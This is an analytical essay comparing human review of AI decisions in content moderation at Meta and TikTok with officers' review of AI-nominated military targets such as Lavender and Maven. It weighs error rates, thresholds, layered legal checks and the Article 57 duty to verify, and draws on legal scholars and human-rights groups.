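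Employees who may lose their jobs have a reason to be critical, and they probably hear more about failures than about the posts the AI handles well. But their account and Meta's average could both be right. Suppose people wrongly remove 10 posts in every 100 they take down. If AI wrongly removed 7 in every 100 in the languages that account for four-fifths of removals, and 15.5 in every 100 in the others, it would still make 13 percent fewer mistakes overall.

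As an example of how badly moderation software can perform in one language, the digital rights group EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. This presumably means that 77 percent of what it deleted was harmless. The figure describes older software, so it can't be used to judge current models.

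TikTok also announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). In July 2026 it cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore, and further layoffs were reported in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). The following month it began offering redundancy agreements in Dublin, where it planned to create 320 posts but employ about 300 fewer people overall (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026).

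AI is one reason for these losses. Another is that the platforms are moving some of the work elsewhere, as the journalist Dan Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*.

TikTok says that automated systems made more than 97 percent of its 188 million video removals in the second quarter of 2026. That count excludes cases where a moderator watched a flagged video and left it up, which may be the hardest decisions. People may therefore have made more than 3 percent of TikTok's moderation decisions.

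### What a mistake is measured against

Meta's claim of 13 percent fewer mistakes depends on who decides what a mistake is. Meta bases its published precision figures on samples of removed content that its own labellers judge again under its own rules. It has not said whether it tested the language models the same way, but it says it compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. "Fewer mistakes than humans" may therefore mean that the models agree with Meta's experts more often than ordinary reviewers do.

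Such a result would still be useful, because an ordinary reviewer may have seconds per post and an expert may have longer. But agreement can hide shared mistakes here, as it does in audits of moderators. Meta's language models learned partly from past human decisions on appeals, according to heise online. If the reviewers who made those decisions misread the same Arabic phrase, the models could repeat the mistake on every post that contains the phrase.

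If one model makes every decision and misunderstands a rule, it will also remove nearly all the affected posts, whereas if one moderator in ten misunderstands the rule, most of those posts still reach someone who understands it. An average error rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, although users who write about the affected subject would notice the difference immediately.

Meta has also started using AI to help estimate how much forbidden content people see on its platforms. This could make the estimates cheaper and more frequent. But if the model used for measurement misses the same violations as the model used for enforcement, the estimate will leave them out too. People need to check a sample without seeing what either model decided.

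An army that wanted to show that software could replace its reviewers would probably start with the officers' past decisions, because it has those in large numbers. If the officers approved nearly everything, a model trained on their decisions would learn to do the same, and would agree with them very often. That agreement would not show whether the model caught more wrong nominations than the officers did.

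### Overseeing each case or overseeing the system

If the important decisions come before any single review, it may be a mistake to concentrate on the reviewer at all. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek makes this argument about platforms in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). In her view, most discussion treats moderation as a rough copy of a court, with moderators applying rules to one post after another. Lawmakers who think this way try to make platforms accountable by giving users more rights in individual cases.

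Douek wants regulation to focus on decisions made "upstream of any individual case". For a platform, these would include where to set a threshold, how many Arabic speakers to hire and what to count as an error. According to the legal review site Jotwell, her approach draws more on administrative law, which governs how agencies work, than on how judges decide cases. *A New Policy Framework for Governing Collective Sentiment in Online Communities* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) quotes her as saying that the case-by-case approach produces "accountability theater rather than actual accountability".

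The worked example above supports her. All three columns of the table would satisfy a rule that an officer must approve every nomination, even though wrong approvals range from 60 to 400. An inspector who examined the threshold, the staffing and a sample of the added names would see the difference.

The best-known reply comes from another legal scholar, Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. As the title suggests, she thinks Douek's picture of earlier scholarship is partly a straw man. She also objects that Douek needs to do more than loosely label certain matters "systemic". She sees a system as "both the ocean and the wave", so she thinks a theory of moderation has to include individual decisions as well as the structure around them.

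A practical reason to agree with Klonick is that people who oversee a system often learn what is wrong with it from individual cases. A user who appeals because a platform has mistaken a news report for propaganda may reveal a fault that affects thousands of other posts. EFF therefore asks for both regular audits of automated systems and appeals that human moderators decide promptly.

The case for individual review is stronger in war, because the law requires a judgment about each attack. A commander can't justify an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm by showing that the system is right 90 percent of the time. Someone still has to consider who is in the targeted building that day. But that person can't fix a bad threshold by reviewing targets one at a time, so the army also needs someone to oversee the threshold.

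System-level oversight doesn't require an inspector to learn the identity of a source or publish a list of targets, which is a particular advantage for armies. The inspector can check how often a threshold changed, how many names each change added and how many hours of review were available. But the inspector must be independent of the commander who wants more targets, or the inspection may become a formality too.

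### Who may change the settings for targets

No army has published its rules for who may change such a threshold. The Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described two ways of loosening the criteria, a lower threshold when targets ran out and a broader definition of a Hamas operative. (The IDF denies that any AI system identifies militants.)

Broadening the definition can do more damage than lowering the score threshold. If the software correctly identifies a policeman as someone who works for Hamas, an audit that uses the broader definition will count the nomination as correct. Measured accuracy could even improve while the army nominates more people it has no legal basis to attack.

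Individual officers could apparently increase the number of possible targets too. The officer who said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system did so, as far as he described it, without anyone else's approval, though he did not lower Lavender's threshold.

A threshold or definition determines which people the force will consider attacking, much like the broad sets of permitted targets that NATO's member governments approve. It would therefore make sense for an army to treat a change to a threshold or definition as a change to its rules of engagement, with a named person responsible and a legal review. At present, software can make such a change look like a technical adjustment.

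Small changes to the threshold need as much attention as large ones. Suppose an army starts with the 1,000 nominations in the example, 100 of them wrong, and adds 100 names, 40 of them wrong. The error rate for the whole list rises only from 10 to 12.7 percent, too little for an audit of 300 names to detect reliably. After ten such steps, the list has 2,000 names, 500 of them wrong. If the army had checked the 100 names added in the first step, it would have found immediately that 40 were wrong.

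### Whether the reviewer will stay

A reviewer who rejects very little can easily seem like a delay. At the old threshold, the reviewer rejects 85 of 1,000 nominations, which prevents 40 mistaken attacks on people but also blocks 45 correct nominations. A commander who looked into the rejections could reasonably complain that review was losing real targets. The mistaken attacks it prevents are much harder to see, because nobody knows which approvals would have been wrong.

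Platforms have already partly acted on this reasoning. Once tests show that a model makes fewer mistakes than reviewers, paying the reviewers is hard to justify. An army would be less concerned about wages, because a few hundred analysts cost little compared with the weapons they help to aim, and more concerned about the minutes that review takes, especially when the target may move.

Armies also have reasons to keep the reviewer that don't apply to Meta. The IDF and American commanders have both said publicly that people make the final decision, and an officer who signs can be held legally responsible. An army can keep that promise while giving the officer less and less to do, by shortening the check, letting one signature cover a batch of names, or approving a whole list in advance, as the Lavender officers said happened.

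Armies short of targets will probably lower the threshold before they add reviewers, because changing a number takes minutes and training an analyst takes months. The added nominations will be wrong more often than the old ones, but the approval rate will barely change. Officers will probably keep their formal role, but careful review will shrink first for junior suspects and survive longest for senior commanders and for strikes expected to kill many civilians, much as Meta keeps human reviewers for its highest-risk decisions. It would count against the first prediction if an army raised its threshold when the queue grew too long, or refused to lower it until somebody had checked the names that would be added.

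## Whether the comparison holds, premise by premise

Using moderation queues to predict target review assumes that officers will behave roughly as moderators do. The argument for that assumption has four premises:

1. Both tasks have a machine that selects items, a person who confirms them, more items than that person has time for, and output that somebody counts.
2. In content moderation, this arrangement leads to hasty and often mistaken review.
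3. The arrangement itself causes the haste and the mistakes, rather than low pay, outsourcing or vague rules.
4. Target review has no safeguard strong enough to prevent the same result.

If all four premises are true, we should expect human review of targets to be hasty and often mistaken too. Nobody appears to have made the argument in this form, so the best objections come from people answering related claims.

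### A nomination may be a finished dossier

A moderator opens a post that nobody has investigated, while a targeting officer may open a file that analysts have worked on for months. In Ekelhof's example of an oil refinery, hitting the wrong part could start a large fire, endanger people nearby and damage the refinery beyond repair, so planners need somebody who knows how it works. Many staff from several commands review such a target before the commander sees it, so an officer who approves it in a minute may be confirming a well-supported conclusion.

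This objection is right about refineries, but the Israeli officers who described Lavender said the army turned to software because it could not build tens of thousands of files by hand. There is also American evidence that approvals can run at a moderator's pace. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review from the University of Southern Denmark, cites a senior US targeting expert who spoke to Bloomberg well before the war with Iran. He described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." and said he could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

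One expert's best hour is not an average, and colleagues may have vetted the targets before he saw them. The lower figure shows that a two-minute approval doesn't require AI. We can't tell from pace alone whether the officer received a finished dossier or a bare flag. It would be more useful to know how much of the evidence a person had examined before the officer opened the file.

If nobody has examined any of it, the officer is in a moderator's position or a worse one. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes classification, which is deciding whether somebody belongs to an armed group, from identification, which is deciding whether the person at a certain place is the one on the list. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform only has to classify him, and a soldier looking for one named commander only has to identify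 him. An army that picks names out of data and then searches for those people has to do both, whereas a moderator has no second step because the post is already on the screen. If each step were right 90 percent of the time and the mistakes were unrelated, both would be right in only 81 percent of cases.

The first premise holds when software nominates targets in bulk and somebody counts the output, as one Israeli source said happened in his division, but not when analysts develop targets one at a time.

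### How bad moderation is

"Hasty and often mistaken" is a little too strong. Moderators do decide quickly, but by the platforms' own figures they are wrong only about one time in ten. The patent examiners are better evidence than the moderators that less time leads to worse decisions.

The argument works even with a weaker version of the premise, that moderators work fast and get about a tenth of their decisions wrong, because that error rate is high when mistakes kill people. But we can't infer from an overall error rate how many wrong nominations officers would catch.

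### Whether trained officers would do better

Officers have careers and professional training that many moderators lack, and they know that people will die because of their decisions. At least some of these differences probably affect how they review targets.

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people with good character and well-trained judgment can use software responsibly without seeing how it reaches its results, as long as they know enough about what it does. Such people notice things that no rulebook lists. In one of their examples, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, but the person reviewing the video sees that he isn't carrying a weapon, so the mistake goes no further.

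The reviewer in this example has a video that shows the mistake. An officer who has only a name, a score and a voice recording may have excellent judgment but no evidence that would reveal a mistake. Wood and Rebera also describe judgment as a finite resource. If they are right, training may improve every decision, but officers may still judge the hundredth file of a shift less carefully than the first. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, and they accept that a person who formally approves each step may be unable to intervene when it matters. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* finds a similar weakness in the law of war, which presumes that people remain sufficiently aware of what their software produces. It calls this picture of the decision-maker idealised.

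The study of patent examiners comes closest to testing whether professional status protects review when time is short. The examiners are trained government employees, yet they granted more applications, apparently including worse ones, when promotion cut their time. Low pay and outsourcing can't easily explain that. But no lives depended on their decisions, so the study can't show how much raising the stakes would have helped. The West Point cadets were harder to mislead than civilians, but each judged only ten aircraft, so their results are weak evidence about how they would review a long queue.

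Accountability may also protect the quality of review less than one would hope. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025), the legal scholar Marta Bo responds to Kevin Jon Heller's point that a soldier who kills civilians through an honest mistake generally commits no war crime. Bo agrees that this gap exists but wants to change the law so that it is not inevitable. An officer who sincerely believed a bad file is therefore unlikely to be convicted of a war crime, though the army could still discipline him if anyone discovered the mistake. Moderators may well answer for ordinary mistakes more often than officers do, since a moderator in Phoenix could lose his job over an audit score below 95 percent.

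Knowing that lives are at stake does not always make an officer more reluctant to approve a target, because a man whose nomination he rejects might fire a rocket the following week. Nadibaidze and colleagues discuss "action bias", a tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better, and expect faster decisions to make it worse.

Moderators' mistakes might also come from the difficulty of the task. Dave Willner, Facebook's former policy head, thinks people are "bad at content moderation". In Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, he gives the example of breastfeeding photographs. Even if everyone agrees that these should stay up, moderators will still make mistakes when they apply the policy to enormous numbers of images. If Willner is right, more time would help moderators less than the argument assumes. The same would be true of people reviewing military targets,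 because deciding who counts as a militant is at least as hard as recognising a permitted photograph.

A cause specific to armies is a bigger problem for the comparison. Nadibaidze and colleagues attribute the destruction in Gaza to how people and software worked together under particular doctrines and rules of engagement, rather than to the software's technical features. A short check may therefore be a matter of policy, as the Lavender check apparently was, and research on moderators explains very little about such policies.

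Low pay and outsourcing are thus probably not the main reasons reviewers make mistakes. The review arrangement isn't the only cause either, and training should help wherever officers have evidence to examine and permission to act on their doubts.

### Whether later checks would catch the mistake

Unlike a post, a target normally has to pass several more people after the first review, and defenders of current practice rely heavily on this. In an Opinio Juris post on the conflicting accounts of Lavender, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say such tools are only a very preliminary part of the process. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then study the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send targets back. Another defender, John Tramazzo, quoted by Nadibaidze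 and colleagues, writes that people will and must always check a proposed target, whatever its origin.

According to Ekelhof, NATO's written doctrine requires the people who validate a target to make sure that the analysis behind it is accurate and credible, even though others have already vetted the intelligence.

The best testimony that later checks work comes from a critic of Elliott, a former US military lawyer named Cox. He wrote in the comments under the post that he had taken part in thousands of target reviews and had very often found problems that a non-specialist would have missed. He said that raising them had several times prevented a mistake that would certainly have caused civilian casualties.

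Cox also makes clear when this safeguard weakens. His reviews took place late in the war in Afghanistan, where the fighting was on a much smaller scale than in Gaza. He thinks a lawyer should review every file when there is time, but that the law doesn't require it, because commanders and staff who know the law can apply it themselves. He may be right about the law, but this means an army can drop the check when the number of targets rises, which may be when the list contains more mistakes.

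Staff also cut back harm estimates when time is short. Cox explains that they make a formal estimate only for attacks planned in advance. If a target may soon disappear, aircrew or a forward observer can make a shortened estimate, and an attack in defence of troops needs no estimate of this kind, although the law on civilian harm still applies. Even in a formal estimate, staff assume the target has been correctly identified, so they don't count a civilian wrongly listed as a militant in the file.

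Elliott tried to work out whether Israeli lawyers could have reviewed targets fast enough at the start of the war. The air force reported 3,600 targets in about 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimated that the command responsible for Gaza had a maximum of about 50 lawyers working in rotation, and Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. He found it implausible that so few people could review targets diligently at that rate.

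His figures don't quite prove it. Ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have almost 17 minutes for each, far longer than a moderator gets. That could be enough for a rocket launch site that analysts had confirmed before the war, but it would be very little for an unfamiliar family home. The true average would be lower if the lawyers rejected many targets, since they would have to read those files too.

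Extra checks help much less if later checkers rely on the earlier approval. Suppose 100 wrong nominations reach a first officer, who catches 40. Two more people then check the remaining 60 in turn, and either can stop a strike. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What the two later checkers do | Wrong nominations approved in the end |
|---|---|
| There are no later checkers | 60 |
| Look afresh, and each catches 40% of those that reach them | 22 |
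| Read the same file carefully, when half of the original 100 mistakes left no trace in it | 50 |
| Mostly trust the first officer, and each catches 10% | 49 |

The table assumes that each careful checker reading the same file catches 80 percent of the mistakes the file could reveal. Together, these checkers catch nearly all of those mistakes, but they still let through about as many wrong nominations as checkers who mostly trust the first approval.

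The American program Skynet looked for terrorist couriers by comparing people's travel and phone calls with those of known couriers. Nadibaidze and colleagues recount that it gave a high score to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work as a journalist involved similar journeys and calls. Even ten careful analysts could all have mistaken him for a courier if they studied only those records, but looking up his job would have given any of them good reason to doubt it.

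Public accounts don't establish how often later checkers in targeting look this far. Cox's interventions suggest that some checkers examine files afresh, but the Washington Post reported that senior Israeli commanders couldn't tell which recommendations had come from an algorithm.

Elliott and Cox disagree about how separate the checkers should be. Elliott wants a firewall between the intelligence staff who develop targets and the operations staff who plan attacks, so that the people who carry out strikes don't also decide whom to strike. He is alarmed by Fire Factory, an Israeli tool that Mimran and Dahan describe as combining target development with the choice of weapons. He also cites an Australian inquiry in which a witness said that operations staff in Afghanistan had undercut the intelligence staff's ability to do their job. Cox replies that no such firewall exists, and that creating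 one would increase the risk to civilians because the two groups need to work closely together.

Both could be partly right. A later checker who talks to the analysts will find more mistakes than one who sees only a summary. But a checker who shares the analysts' deadline, or who helped choose the target, will find it awkward to object. Elliott quotes another military lawyer, Todd Huntley, who says that legal advisers must attend the planning meetings because they can't understand a strike well enough if they join the process moments before it.

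Layered approval is the best reason to expect target review to do better than moderation. But it can fail even when every checker is conscientious, if none of them has evidence that the first officer lacked.

### The duty to do everything feasible

Officers who review targets also have a legal duty that moderators don't. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking a lawful military target, not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also part of customary law, which can bind states that have not joined a treaty.

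Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building. Carefully checking whether the intended building was a lawful target could not have prevented that. By the same reasoning, the duty applies when an army chooses the characteristics that its software looks for and sets the threshold. A commander can't satisfy it just by having an officer approve each name at the end.

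"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads the rule as requiring an army to take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Lower volume is part of that disadvantage, because officers who spend longer on each nomination review fewer of them.

Legal obligations therefore depend on the quality of the list. Wolf imagines a precaution that halves the share of wrong nominations. On a list of 1,000, it removes 100 mistakes if two in ten nominations are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong. The law might require the precaution in the first case but not in the second, even if the delay were the same. An army that doesn't know how often its software is wrong can't make this comparison, so Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first possible precaution. The legal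 assessment also depends on the operator's catch rate, which Wolf calls the "detection rate".

The law doesn't specify how high that rate must be. Bo asks whether an autonomous weapon would be unlawful in itself if it were wrong 50 or 70 percent of the time, and finds wide disagreement about how much error is tolerable. She also notes that comparing software with people is difficult because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

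Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that if an army chooses an AI-based method that leaves less time for verification, the resulting hurry can't justify skipping precautions that would otherwise be feasible. Without this limit, an army could cause its own shortage of time and then claim that the precautions weren't "feasible".

The battlefield sometimes leaves very little time for review. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote a report on Ukraine that says only two to five seconds pass in practice between identifying a target and engaging it. A list of tens of thousands of junior suspects is different, because the army that made it could have made a shorter one and reviewed it more slowly.

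Wolf and Human Rights Watch may disagree about such a list. Wolf would let a commander count the targets lost to slower review as a military disadvantage. Human Rights Watch also accepts that feasibility depends on circumstances, but it excludes a shortage of time that the army created. Its position seems better, because otherwise an army could weaken its own duty to verify by lowering the threshold for nominating targets. A lower threshold lengthens the queue, so each extra minute of review means more targets lost.

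### What the specialists recommend

Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using any AI system as a basis for targeting decisions until they have safeguards in place, including one that keeps the speed and scale of the work within users' cognitive capacities. The group fears that the standard of civilian protection will otherwise gradually fall as armies get used to limited human judgment.

The legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the idea that software is harmless if it only advises. They argue, based on the reports about Israel, that such systems could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. They want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Bo adds in a separate article that targeting errors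 often come from a chain of human and machine mistakes, so it makes little sense to ask whether humans or machines are more accurate.

The researchers in Southern Denmark doubt that anyone could impose a general limit on the speed of targeting, but they want limits in some settings, especially towns and cities. They also want regular audits of how well people exercise judgment when they use the software. They think software could benefit civilians too, for instance by helping to warn people in danger zones early enough for them to flee.

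Defenders of current practice put more trust in existing procedures. Cox thinks it equally reasonable to conclude that the Israeli military cares deeply about the law and has used technology to improve its targeting. He also objects to accusing an army of serious crimes on the word of anonymous sources whose reliability outsiders can't judge. His objection is a fair warning about the 20-second figure and much of the other evidence from Gaza, though it would be more persuasive if armies published their own figures.

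Wolf and Human Rights Watch draw no comparison with content moderation, nor do Nadibaidze and colleagues in their discussion of risks or Dorsey and Bo in their abstract. Specialists more often compare decision-support systems with autonomous weapons, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) do in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite healthcare, transport and aviation for evidence of automation bias. Those fields have good experiments, but there is good reason to study moderators too, despite the differences between moderation and targeting. Moderators spend their shifts confirming hundreds of separate flags while their output is counted, which pilots don't normally do.

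### Differences between the two jobs

Some of those differences should make target review better than moderation, and others should make it worse. In the table, "better" means a difference should help an army prevent or correct wrong approvals.

| | Content moderation | Target review | Effect on target review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually a post or an account | Lives, including those a missed target might take | Unclear: officers may take more care, or fear missing an attacker |
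| Reversibility | The platform can restore a post | Nobody can reverse a death | Worse |
| Appeal | The user can usually appeal | The person attacked can't | Worse |
| Share of wrong flags | Varies widely, and is high in many queues of user reports | About 10% in one reported sample | Unclear: there are fewer mistakes to catch, but rare ones are easier to miss |
| Information per item | Usually the whole post, sometimes without its context | Anything from a name and a score to a long dossier | Unclear: depends on the file |
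| Deception | Users disguise forbidden content | Fighters hide among civilians | Worse |
| Legal duty to verify | Mainly the platform's own rules, plus laws on appeals and reporting | Everything feasible, before every attack | Better, if somebody enforces it |
| Secrecy | Platforms publish some error and appeal figures | Armies publish almost none | Worse |
| Later checks before action | Often none | Several, on paper | Better, if the checkers look afresh |

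The lack of an appeal removes one of the main ways to discover that an officer approved a wrong nomination, but it doesn't make the officer more likely to approve one. The legal duty should make officers more careful, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether it does.

Deception affects human review differently in war than in content moderation. A spammer who misspells a forbidden word may get his own post past the filter, whereas a militant who gives his phone to a neighbour may get the neighbour nominated. Wolf notes that when fighters mix with civilians, software may have to combine many weak signs because it has no single reliable one, such as a uniform. An officer will find it hard to spot a mistake in such a combination, because each sign may be accurate and still point to the wrong man.

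The share of wrong flags can also change quickly. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite Bloomberg's report that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Maven, or 30 percent when it was cloudy or snowing. These figures are at least two years old, and because they may include tanks the software missed, they don't give the share of flags that were wrong. They do show that an officer who has learned on clear days how far to trust the software may trust it too much when it snows. Moderators have a similar problem when a new slang word or an unfamiliar war changes what people post, but a platform can recheck the posts the next morning.
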